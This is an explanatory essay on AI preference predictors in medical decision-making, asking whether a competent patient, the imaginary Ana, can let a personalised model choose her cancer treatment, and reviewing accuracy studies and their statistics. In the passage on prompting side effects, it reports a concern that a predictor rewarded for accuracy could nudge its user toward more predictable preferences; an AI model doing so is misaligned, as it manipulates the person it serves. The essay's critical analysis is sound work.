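# AI preference predictors as chosen proxies for competent people

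## From patients who cannot decide to people who would rather not

A preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that forecasts which option a particular person would choose, or which option fits her values. Bioethicists proposed such models for patients who can no longer make their own medical decisions, for example because of a coma or advanced dementia. Someone else then has to decide, often without knowing what the patient would have wanted. In principle, the same kind of model could also serve people who are able to decide but would prefer not to. Writers on the subject have discussed this second use much less, and most of their arguments need some adapting before they apply to it.

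### Deciding for someone who cannot

A person is competent to make a particular decision if she can understand, appreciate and reason about it and communicate a choice. Current work very often divides competence into these four abilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, and some writers add the person's values as a fifth element. A man who can recite the risks of refusing an operation but feels certain that they could never apply to him understands the risks without appreciating them. Competence varies with the decision, so someone with mild dementia may be able to choose what to eat and whom to see but not to weigh one course of chemotherapy against another. In many Western jurisdictions, according to the encyclopedia, the law presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions.

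The presumption is quite often wrong in hospitals. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked competence when key medical decisions had to be made. A person can prepare for this by writing an advance directive while still competent, stating how doctors should treat her later or who should decide for her. *Case and Commentary* (2009), in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, discusses Mr. Abbot, who had Alzheimer's disease and developed acute pneumonia. His directive, on a plain reading, ruled out intubation, in which doctors pass a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can breathe for the patient. But his whole family wanted to try it for a short time.

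Mr. Abbot's relatives were acting as his surrogates, people who decide for a patient who lacks the capacity to do so. Two standards guide surrogates. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate decides as the patient would have decided. The family would have to work out whether Mr. Abbot would have changed his instructions had he known that he would be living happily with Alzheimer's, that the pneumonia would be acute, and that his family would be united in wanting the attempt. Nobody can check the answer with him, and the commentary raises the suspicion that relatives who set aside his written words are substituting their own preferences for his. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses whatever would benefit the patient most, which for Mr. Abbot would mean comparing the discomfort and risks of the tube with the contented life it might give back to him.

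Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order among these guides. Surrogates should first follow what the patient expressed, in a directive or in conversation. If he expressed nothing relevant, they should infer what he would want from his values and past choices. They should fall back on best interests only when they know nothing about his values or past choices, or when he has never been competent. The usual reason for putting substituted judgment ahead of best interests is respect for autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, others can still respect the autonomy of a patient who cannot decide now by following or reconstructing the autonomous decision he would have made.

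### How the two predictors came about

This scheme's weakness is largely practical. Most people never complete an advance directive, and existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand. Surrogates must then guess what the patient would want, and they guess wrong in about a third of cases. Many suffer stress and guilt, sometimes long afterward.

The idea that a model might help goes back to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007). They found that a preliminary indicator based only on population data predicted patients' preferences as accurately as surrogates did, and they expected a refined version to do better. They also raised the question, which persists, of whether patients care more about who makes decisions for them or about what is decided.

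Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, developed the idea into a detailed proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a representative sample of adults about how they would want to be treated in various states of incapacity, then look for correlations between their answers and characteristics such as age, gender, education and religiousness. Their example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has a less than 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The predictor would estimate her preference from the preferences of people like her in similar circumstances. In a companion paper, *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014), Rid and Wendler explain that patients often receive treatment that does not match their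 preferences and values, and that the people who decide for them carry a heavy burden. They hoped the predictor would ease both problems.

Critics objected that even a correct prediction for the 57-year-old rests on what other people told a survey and may have nothing to do with her own reasons. The personalised predictor was a response to this complaint. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops at home. Doctors resuscitate her, but the lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain, and six months later they diagnose a persistent vegetative state. She depends on artificial nutrition and hydration and left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the treatment to continue.

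An older kind of model might predict that most young women with a background like S's would not want tube feeding in her condition. Earp and colleagues propose instead to further train a large language model on material specific to S, such as her emails, medical records and any answers she once gave to questions about treatment. This model might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, distinguishes two aims in this proposal, which are to match what the patient would have chosen as closely as possible and to rely on evidence about her in particular. Marchegiani doubts that a language model can meet both aims unless the patient's records already contain the relevant evidence. In that case, she would rather have software find the patient's original statements and show them to the family.

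The personalised predictor is still at an early stage. Its proponents, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they have not yet completed a detailed prototype, although another group has built and tested something similar using other machine-learning methods.

### Ana's request

All of this work concerns patients who cannot speak for themselves. Rid and Wendler would use their predictor only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which option is clinically better for her. Earp and colleagues likewise offer theirs as an aid to surrogates. The critics mostly discuss the same patients. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 articles and commentaries and collected their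 reasons for and against using AI predictors for incapacitated patients.

Ana, an imaginary patient, is competent and has early breast cancer. Her surgeon offers her two treatments. One is an operation that removes the tumour and leaves the breast, followed by some weeks of radiotherapy. The other removes the whole breast and will probably spare her the radiotherapy. The surgeon expects similar survival either way, but the burdens differ. The first treatment means repeated hospital visits and perhaps more worry about the breast she keeps, while the second means a larger operation and a permanent change to her body. Ana understands all of this easily. She also has a personalised predictor, built by a company from years of her messages and diaries, her past medical decisions and a long interview about what matters to her. She does not want to make this choice, so she asks the predictor to make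 it and tells the surgeon that she will have whichever treatment it picks.

As with the unconscious 57-year-old, the clinical evidence does not settle what to do for Ana, so a good decision depends on how she would weigh one burden against another. But the two problems that Rid and Wendler set out to ease look different when the patient can talk. The burden of deciding now falls on Ana instead of her relatives. The other problem, that nobody knows what the patient would want, can be solved by asking her. Ana's surgeon could check the model's answer this way at any time, but doing so would return to her the task she is trying to give away.

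Substituted judgment does not fit Ana's case neatly either. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper mainly about children, divides the standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity?) and a moral claim (that the right decision is the one that matches the answer). Ana has capacity, so the question for her is what she would decide if she were willing to decide. It is far from obvious that the moral claim also holds for that question.

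Proponents have discussed competent patients directly, but only briefly. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argued that a predictor cannot respect the autonomy of a patient who no longer has any capacity to decide. If matching a patient's values were enough, he said, it would be enough for competent patients too, and a doctor could give a competent patient a placebo without telling her, on the reasonable assumption that she would have preferred it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, replied that respect for autonomy takes different forms in different circumstances. They wrote that the current choices of competent patients have "clear priority", and that deception undermines those choices even when it fits the patient's values. In their view, inferring a choice from a patient's values is appropriate only once she can no longer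 choose directly.

This answers Annoni's placebo case, in which the doctor goes behind the patient's back. Its implications for Ana are less clear, because nobody is overriding or deceiving her, and her current choice is to let the model pick. The priority principle could be extended to her case in two ways. It may require the surgeon to honour her decision to delegate, like any other decision she makes about her care. Or it may require Ana to choose between the two operations herself, since that is the choice the surgeon will act on, and a prediction can replace it only when she is unable to make it. Earp and colleagues were writing about patients whose choices a predictor might override, and their reply does not settle which reading is right for a patient who asks for the prediction.

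The existing proposal closest to what Ana wants is probably one that Earp and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, take up from two of their commentators. A personalised predictor could draft an advance directive while the person is still competent, and she would then approve or correct it. Like Ana, she would be using a model to state her preferences while competent, but nothing it produced would take effect until she had read it and agreed, a step Ana wants to skip.

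### Adviser, default or binding proxy

How much Ana hands over depends on what happens after the model makes its prediction. Rid and Wendler distinguished several uses of their predictor, which Funer and Hempeler summarise as a discussion aid, a weak default that guides the decision unless a surrogate objects, and a strong default that guides it unless there are compelling reasons to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values. The boundaries between these uses are slightly different for a competent person, because she can object herself.

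When the model is used as an adviser, Ana sees its prediction of which treatment she would favour, and then she decides. People often get this kind of help from friends. Someone torn between two flats might ask an old friend which would suit her, then sign whichever lease she likes. The friend may influence her a great deal, but the lease doesn't begin until she signs it.

When the model's choice is the default, it goes ahead unless Ana vetoes it. A recipe-box company works this way when it picks a subscriber's meals for next week based on her past orders and ships them unless she changes the selection by Wednesday. The subscriber keeps the final say with very little effort, but her silence is hard to interpret, since she may have looked at the menu and liked it or may never have opened the email. Ana also has to think about the two operations to know whether she wants to use her veto, which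 is what she hoped to avoid.

A model acting as a binding proxy makes a choice that takes effect without the patient approving it. An investor accepts a similar arrangement when she gives a portfolio manager full discretion and learns which shares she owns from the quarterly statement. She can dismiss the manager, but the trades already made still stand. Dismissing the model would likewise not undo surgery, which is harder to reverse than a trade. Even under Rid and Wendler's strong default, a human may depart from the prediction for a good enough reason. Funer and Hempeler mention a bolder proposal to give an algorithm the authority to decide, but it covers patients who cannot speak for themselves and have no legally authorised surrogate.

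The adviser raises few new problems of principle, although it may well influence Ana more than she realises. Ana is asking for the binding proxy, which is the harder case.

Her request is also ambiguous, which matters for all three roles. "Choose for me" can mean "choose what is wisest" or "choose what I would choose". Suppose Ana has always chosen to get unpleasant things over with at once, even when patience would have served her better. A wise counsellor might recommend the smaller operation and the weeks of radiotherapy, because she will be glad of it in ten years. A faithful model of Ana might well pick the larger operation, because that is what she tends to do. If she wanted wisdom, the model has let her down by copying her impatience, but if she wanted her own choice, the counsellor has replaced it with a better one that she did not ask for.

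A request for the wisest choice is close to the best interests standard, and it is a familiar kind of deference. People defer to doctors and lawyers because these know things that they do not, and an experienced surgeon may be a better person to ask than any model of Ana. A request for her own choice is close to substituted judgment, and it is odder, because Ana is herself the leading authority on the subject. What she wants is for something else to do the choosing while the result stays the one she would have reached. Preference predictors are built for this second request. (It has an ambiguity of its own, since the choice Ana would probably make and the choice that best fits her values can come apart.)

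When a competent person appoints a model of her values to decide for her, does its choice have the same authority as her own would have had? And if the model picks exactly what she would have picked, has she made the choice herself?

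## How preference predictors work and how often they are right

Preference predictors differ mainly in the evidence they use. Developers can use survey data, personal records, an interview with the person, as in Ana's case, or the person's answers to invented dilemmas.

Researchers test all of these in roughly the same way. They ask competent people questions, have a model or a relative answer the same questions on their behalf, and calculate the share of answers that match, called the agreement rate. The usual figure for human surrogates is about 68%, from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of studies on how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. In *AJOB Empirical Bioethics*, Howard and colleagues give a range of 54% to 68% for questions about whether a loved one would accept or refuse a treatment. Random guessing would score 50% on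 those questions, so relatives at the bottom of the range did barely better than chance.

### Regression on survey answers

Rid and Wendler's predictor would turn its survey into predictions by regression, a statistical procedure that finds how much weight to put on each characteristic, such as age or education. For a yes-or-no question the usual form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the person's characteristics, the b's are the weights, and p is the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics would say yes. The procedure picks the weights that make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible. To use the model, a doctor enters a new patient's characteristics and reads off p. If p is above one half, the model predicts a yes. The output describes a group, as in the example from *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated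 Patients, and Why?* of telling a family that 90% of people like the patient want to be intubated.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) described the first machine-learning version. It used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of health and ageing to try to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation. One model was trained on demographic data alone, another on the kind of information in a hospital's electronic records, and a personalised one on richer information about individual preferences. The paper also compared the models' predictions with those of the participants' partners.

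All three models predicted more accurately than the partners. The best agreement rate was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds in which the developers trained a model on four fifths of the sample and tested it on the remaining fifth. That is slightly higher than the 68% in the 2006 review, but it covers only one question about one treatment. The "personalised" model also had much less information than its name may suggest, because it was trained on survey data and not on diaries.

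### A language model given a person's records

A large language model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A developer can turn this general model into a model of one person by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning continues the training on her records, which changes the model's internal settings so that text like hers becomes more probable. The number of layers the developer changes and the number of passes through her material affect how far her words outweigh the general training. In prompting, the developer leaves the settings unchanged, places her material before the question, and instructs the model to answer as she would.

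Earp and colleagues chose fine-tuning, which can use an archive too long to fit in a prompt. But Marchegiani points out that after fine-tuning, nobody can reliably trace an answer back to a particular email.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can infer people's personalities, rather than their medical preferences, from ordinary writing. The study gave four models the posts of 125 Facebook users, each of whom had written at least 25, and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. It then compared the resulting scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the users' real ones. As a control, it ran the same models without any posts.

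When GPT-4 estimated users' openness to experience from their posts, its average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had an average error of 0.47 without reading anything the users had written. Most of these users were rather open, so a model that assumes everyone is rather open will usually be close. GPT-4's error was only about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users but about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Giving the models more text did not reliably help.

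These models are old or small by current standards, and the average user had written fewer than 900 words. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a predictor from a few Facebook posts, but it is weaker evidence about one built from Ana's years of diaries. The control is useful for testing any predictor. If a model scores just as well without the person's records, the records did not make its predictions more accurate.

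### Interviews and dilemmas

A developer can build a predictor by interviewing a person rather than relying on what she has already written. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,052 American adults selected to resemble the national population. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, asking for their life stories and their views on matters such as policing, and following up on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

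The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would be right about 27% of the time. The simulated people, which the researchers call agents, gave the same answer as the real ones on 68.85% of questions. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, a rate called retest consistency.

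The headline result of the study was 85%, which is the first figure divided by the second:

normalised accuracy = agreement rate ÷ retest consistency

The 85% is therefore the agents' rate of agreement with people divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If a person repeats her own answer 80% of the time, an agent with a normalised accuracy of 85% agrees with her on 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of questions, the same as the surrogates' score. Comparing 85% with 68% doesn't show that the agents beat the relatives, because only the agents' figure has been corrected for human inconsistency. If patients also repeat their treatment choices 80% of the time, the same correction would raise the surrogates' 68% to 85%.

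People on both sides of the debate have treated this ratio as a simple accuracy rate. Earp and colleagues describe it correctly in one passage, but then suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates manage. Marchegiani, arguing against them, writes that the agents inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, describes the ratio correctly and adds that the test covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks.

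The two figures are not comparable, so they don't show whether the agents were more accurate than relatives, less accurate, or about the same. The agents chose among three or four answers, which is harder than guessing yes or no, and they predicted opinions about government spending, while the relatives predicted opinions about ventilators.

Retest consistency is still worth measuring, because if Ana would answer a question differently next week, a mismatch today may reflect her wavering and not the model's error. In principle, though, a model could predict her answers more accurately than her own earlier answers do. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer the rest of the time, at random. Two of her own answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a model that always gives her usual answer will match hers 90%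 of the time.

A more pointed way to ask people about their preferences is to give them dilemmas. A person might choose between a treatment with better long-term survival and one with fewer limitations on daily life, and each choice gives some evidence of how she weighs one against the other. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used this format to test GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose data the researchers generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that varied in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. In some of the experiments, GPT-4 had to predict 20 choices it had not seen. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* gives a success rate of about 70% for such models when patients' preferences are much alike, but leaves open whether the models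 can track individuals whose preferences differ.

Some of the personalised predictor's proponents are now building a version along these lines at the National University of Singapore. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that uses structured scenarios to learn how a user ranks longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, and how that ranking changes with the circumstances. The co-pilot then suggests a treatment in a new scenario and shows which values led to the suggestion. Unlike most systems in the literature, it is meant partly to advise people who can still decide for themselves.

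An early prototype reached 86.7% agreement with its users. This is the highest raw figure discussed here, but NUS Medicine gives it without the number of users, the number of options, or the score of a model that ignores the individual. If the users saw the prototype's suggestion before they chose, some of the agreement may also be due to persuasion.

Better evidence that a person's own past answers improve predictions comes from a lower-stakes task, rating messages about quitting smoking. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten such messages. Language models were given a profile of each smoker and seven of the smoker's ratings, and predicted the other three on a five-point scale. The best models were exactly right 45% to 49% of the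 time, depending on what the smoker was rating. Models given the smoker's characteristics but not the earlier ratings never got above 39%. The best models were still wrong more than half the time, but the earlier ratings made their predictions more accurate, and a personalised predictor depends on that kind of improvement.

### What a high score can hide

Suppose 100 people resemble Ana in every way a survey records, and 70 of them would choose option A. A model that predicts A for all of them has an agreement rate of 70%. It is wrong about the other 30, and it has learned nothing that distinguishes them from the 70.

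Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to expose this. It compares the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement pₑ that one would expect by chance, given how often each side gives each answer:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the example, both p₀ and pₑ are 0.7, so κ is 0. A perfect predictor would have a κ of 1. The best models in the smoking study had a κ between 0.24 and 0.30.

The same question hangs over the Swiss prototype. Its 70.6% would be unimpressive if 70% of the participants wanted resuscitation, and a real achievement if they were evenly split. The comparison with partners doesn't settle this, because a partner who thinks hard about one person can easily do worse than a rule that always gives the popular answer. For the health service such a rule might still be an improvement, since more patients would get what they wanted. It is little comfort to a patient in the minority, and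 she is the one for whom a personalised predictor would make a difference. (S, in the case that Earp and colleagues used to introduce theirs, was supposed to be just such a patient.)

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that language models were good at predicting how people typically answer a question but poor at predicting who would answer differently. They gave six models people's earlier survey answers and had the models predict how the same people would respond to 17 decision tasks. Agreement between predicted and actual answers was 67.8% to 72.0%. But within each question, the correlations between people's predicted and actual answers were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random.

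The models also often erred by being more rational than the people they stood in for. In a scenario about vaccination, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, because harm they cause by acting seems worse to them than harm they allow. Five of the models refused in fewer than 10% of cases. This is a problem for Ana's plan if she wants the choice she would make herself. She tends to get unpleasant things over with, even when that leaves her somewhat worse off, and such a model might ignore this habit and present a more sensible choice as hers.

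Park and colleagues' study has the most encouraging results, which are easier to judge in its current version. For that version, they repeated the survey test with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and included the score for giving the most common answer to every question. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that score and the participants' own retest consistency each method closes.

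| Method | Agreement rate | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Model fine-tuned on participants' responses, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

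Always giving the most common answer would earn a normalised accuracy of about 75% here (59.3 divided by 79.5) without any information about the person, which makes the study's famous 85% less remarkable. Still, predictions based on the interview improve on that baseline by about 10 percentage points, while those based on demographic facts barely improve on it. This is a point in favour of Earp and colleagues' proposal to use information about the patient herself rather than about people like her.

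Park and colleagues also tested whether the simulations captured individuals. A simulation given only demographic facts matched the real person 61% of the time and a generic simulation 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. The interview does not seem to need to be very long. When they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

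The simulations were less successful at predicting choices about money. Participants played five economic games for real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulations had errors of 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information they were given. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so there was some consistency to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this turns into behaviour. This limitation matters for Ana because she wants her model to make a choice.

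### Marchegiani's dilemma

Even a model that predicts well may not be the best way to use the evidence. Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is always either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's records contain beliefs or commitments she expressed herself that show what she would want, doctors and relatives would do better to read them. Without such evidence, the model will still produce an answer by filling the gap with patterns from its general training. It then does what the old population-based predictor did, but its answer appears to reflect the patient's own views.

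She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long exchange about a right-to-die case, Alice had told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A model fine-tuned on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and how seriously. If Alice had never mentioned the subject, the model might predict with equal confidence that she wanted to live.

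In the hardest version of the case, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she had confided her doubts to a friend, but she kept repeating the teaching to her family because she feared their judgment. Fine-tuning would tend to reproduce the view that appears most often, which is the one she was abandoning. The search tool that Marchegiani prefers would quote statements on both sides, with dates and sources.

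Earp and colleagues wrote their survey of objections before this paper appeared, but it can be used to answer the paper. Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss prototype, had already raised the paper's objection that a model falls back on majority views. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model and that only experiments can show how serious the problem is. To the paper's objection that a model is unnecessary, they could reply that it is meant to work out a person's underlying preferences and apply them to a situation she never discussed. Some patients also have nobody who could read and interpret the search results.

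In the interview study, Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For instance, one participant mentioned being enrolled in school, so the model could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work. A search tool might well find the remark, but someone would still have to draw the conclusion. A model can therefore be useful for questions whose answers can be inferred from the interview but aren't stated in it. About half the questions have no real basis in the interview, and Marchegiani's worry still applies to them. A model that answers them in the same confident tone as the others is misleading.

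Marchegiani also objects to treating the interview study as evidence for the proposal at all. The agents had the transcript in their prompt, whereas Earp and colleagues want to fine-tune a model on a much larger and messier archive, which she expects to be less accurate. The current version of the study weakens this objection a little, because its best result came from a fine-tuned model. But that model learned from many participants' responses how to get from an interview to an answer. This is different from fine-tuning on one woman's emails, so Marchegiani's objection still applies. A developer could avoid the problem by combining a search tool that picks out the relevant passages with a language model that reads them and shows which ones it used.

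The search tool alone would not solve Ana's problem. It leaves the interpretation to the family and doctors, and in her case it would show her her own words and she would still have to decide.

### Prompting and its side effects

Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, doubts that language models are the right kind of tool for predicting medical preferences. Earp and colleagues had reasoned that because these models are made for prediction, they should be able to predict such preferences if they have good enough data. Sharadin replies that climate models are made for prediction too, and nobody would expect one to predict medical preferences, whatever data it received. Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a different task from learning to predict a patient's choice.

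This argument is now a somewhat weaker reason to think success is unlikely, because language models trained on next-token prediction did extract something about individuals from interviews, as the table above shows. It is still a good reason not to assume success in untested areas, and nobody has tested whether a model can predict someone's treatment choices from years of their emails.

Sharadin's more practical doubt is that the wording of a question can change a language model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Politeness, punctuation and vocabulary can all have an effect, and in one study he cites, models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. It is therefore unclear which wording elicits the model's real prediction about a patient, and a developer would have to validate a wording for every kind of decision.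 Which wordings work also depends on the model and can change with fine-tuning.

Earp and colleagues accept that prompting is a serious problem. They point to techniques that reduce it, such as asking the question in many ways and combining the answers, and suggest that hospitals might offer staff only well-tested prompts. They add that people are also sensitive to how a question is framed. That is a fair point when comparing the model with surrogates, but it helps less with Ana, because she can notice if she would choose the smaller operation under one description and the larger under another, and think again. If a model picks the smaller operation in 11 wordings out of 20, the result mainly shows that it cannot predict her choice. Someone should show her that split as well as the option that came out ahead.

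Sharadin raises a further objection that fits Ana better than the patients he had in mind. A system rewarded only for accurate prediction can improve its score by getting better at predicting what people want, or by nudging them towards wanting things that are easier to predict. He compares the predictor to the recommendation systems of video platforms, and notes that researchers lack techniques for ruling out such an incentive. An unconscious patient's preferences are largely beyond this kind of influence, but if Ana consults her model every week and the company retrains it on her reactions, its agreement rate might rise partly because she is coming to resemble it. A model that the company trained once on old records and then left alone would have much less opportunity to influence her.

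### The "digital twin" label

Several of these studies call their models digital twins, and Earp and colleagues compare theirs to a "digital psychological twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, think the name overstates what the models are. The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a computer model of a physical thing, such as an aircraft, that is continuously updated with sensor data. Engineers can measure how closely the model follows the original. By this standard, a car's dashboard display counts as a digital twin, but a perfect static 3D model of the car does not. A language model that was fine-tuned last spring and hasn't been updated since is more like the static model.

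Annoni and colleagues also consider what it could mean to call a system a person's "twin". Twins are separate individuals who are very alike, so the word must mean close similarity, not identity. On the least demanding reading, only the output has to be similar, enough that the person, or people who know her well, would recognise the answers as things she could plausibly have said and would be willing to endorse. The "representational" and "phenomenal" readings require more than similar output. They argue that current systems satisfy none of the three readings, and that the label encourages misplaced trust among people facing serious decisions.

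On the least demanding reading of "twin", a simulation only has to produce similar output. One that agrees with a person on 73% of survey questions, when she gives the same answers herself on 80% when asked again, arguably does this within that narrow range. But the label is still unfortunate, because a twin is similar across the board, and the same simulations were no use for predicting how people would share money. Whether a person recognizes herself in a recommendation is also a weaker test than whether it predicts her choice. Ana might read a recommendation for the larger operation and think that it sounds just like her, and then think the same of a recommendation for the smaller one.

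Earp and colleagues do not need the label, as their reply to critics suggests. The critics objected that a language model cannot understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that the predictor has a fairly narrow purpose, to provide information about preferences, and that it can be useful to know whether Grandpa would want treatment in a coma even without knowing exactly why. Their model might also offer reasons for people to assess, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. With a fine-tuned model, though, someone would have to look up the email to make sure it exists.

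### Testing a predictor on someone who can answer

Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She cannot confirm it, she may die, and if she recovers, the experience may have changed her mind. Researchers therefore put hypothetical scenarios to competent people and hope that the results also apply to incapacitated patients. Ana is competent, like the people in the studies, so this particular problem does not arise for her.

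A competent person can also test her own model, which an incapacitated patient cannot do. She might answer 50 questions about treatments before seeing the model's predictions, since they may influence her answers, and then count the matches. The result would be rough. If the model matched her on 35 of the 50, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. But the test would measure how well the model predicts her answers rather than the average participant's, and she could compare its score with the score for always giving the most popular answer. The questions on which she disagrees with the majority would be especially informative.

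Checking the model would also let Ana correct it. She can say that she wrote a certain diary entry during a bad week, or that she left the church years ago. Alice's family, by contrast, cannot know which of her conflicting statements she still believed.

Ana's ability to answer for herself also changes the standard for judging the model's accuracy. In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues thought that a personalised predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Critics replied that this ignores the expense and the loss of privacy, but both sides were comparing the predictor with a relative's guess. Ana's surgeon could ask her instead. In the interview study, people matched their own earlier answers about 80% of the time and the best model matched them 75% of the time, so the model could spare Ana from choosing but wouldn't give a more accurate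 answer.

She also can't test the model on the two operations without making the decision she wants to avoid. She can compare its answers with her own on any number of imagined treatments, but she would have to assume that a model that predicts her answers to hypothetical questions will also predict a real choice with consequences for her body. The economic games give her reason to doubt this, since the simulations that did well on survey questions did no better than the average once people had real money at stake.

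## What "as I would decide" can mean

Developers couldn't build a model from Ana's instruction to "choose what I would choose" without asking her more. She has been frightened since her diagnosis, she is tired, and she doesn't know what living with either treatment would be like. The model could predict the choice she would make in exactly this state, or the choice she would make if some of these things were corrected. Its developers have to decide which choice it should predict, and a forecast that is right for one target can be wrong for another.

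### Four targets for one patient

The most literal target is Ana's likely choice, meaning what she would pick if the surgeon would accept an answer only from her. Fear, fatigue and habit count as part of how she would decide. After three weeks of scans and waiting rooms, she wants it to be over, so she would probably take the larger operation and skip the radiotherapy.

The model could instead select the choice that best fits Ana's present values. Her diaries show that she has swum in the sea most mornings for twenty years, that she likes her body as it is, and that she has regretted nearly every irreversible decision she made in a hurry. On this evidence the smaller operation suits her better, even though she wouldn't choose it this week.

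Another target is Ana's informed choice, the one she would make if she knew everything relevant and reasoned well. She has never waited for the results of a yearly scan on a breast that once had cancer. If she could vividly grasp how badly she would sleep before each result, she might decide that several years of this would be too much and choose the larger operation after all, for a much better reason than wanting to get it over with.

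Finally, the model could forecast which choice Ana will later be glad she made. Ten years from now, the worry has faded, and she barely remembers the sleepless nights and is pleased that she kept her breast. The well-informed Ana of today also knew that the worry would fade, but she took the years of worry into account, which the older Ana no longer does.

Ana's same records therefore support the larger operation on two of these targets and the smaller one on the other two. For many decisions, all four targets would give the same answer, so nobody would need to choose between them. But agreement rates mainly reflect how well a model predicts her likely choice, so a model with a high rate could still be a poor guide to what she values or what she will be glad of.

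### Fears, lapses and deeper values

Schwan, commenting on the personalised predictor, asked its proponents whether it should forecast what the patient would choose or what is most consistent with her values and fundamental commitments. Earp and colleagues answered in 2026 that it should follow her values, because they do not want the model to reproduce decisions that come from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing emotional state. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles stopped her from consenting to intravenous drugs while she had capacity. They think it would be wrong to withhold the drugs for that reason now that she can't decide. They add that the two kinds of prediction lead to the same treatment in most cases.

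One of them had already argued for something similar. Phillips and Wendler (2014) proposed that a surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the influence she wanted to have on others' lives. They offered this as a better reading of substituted judgment than the usual one.

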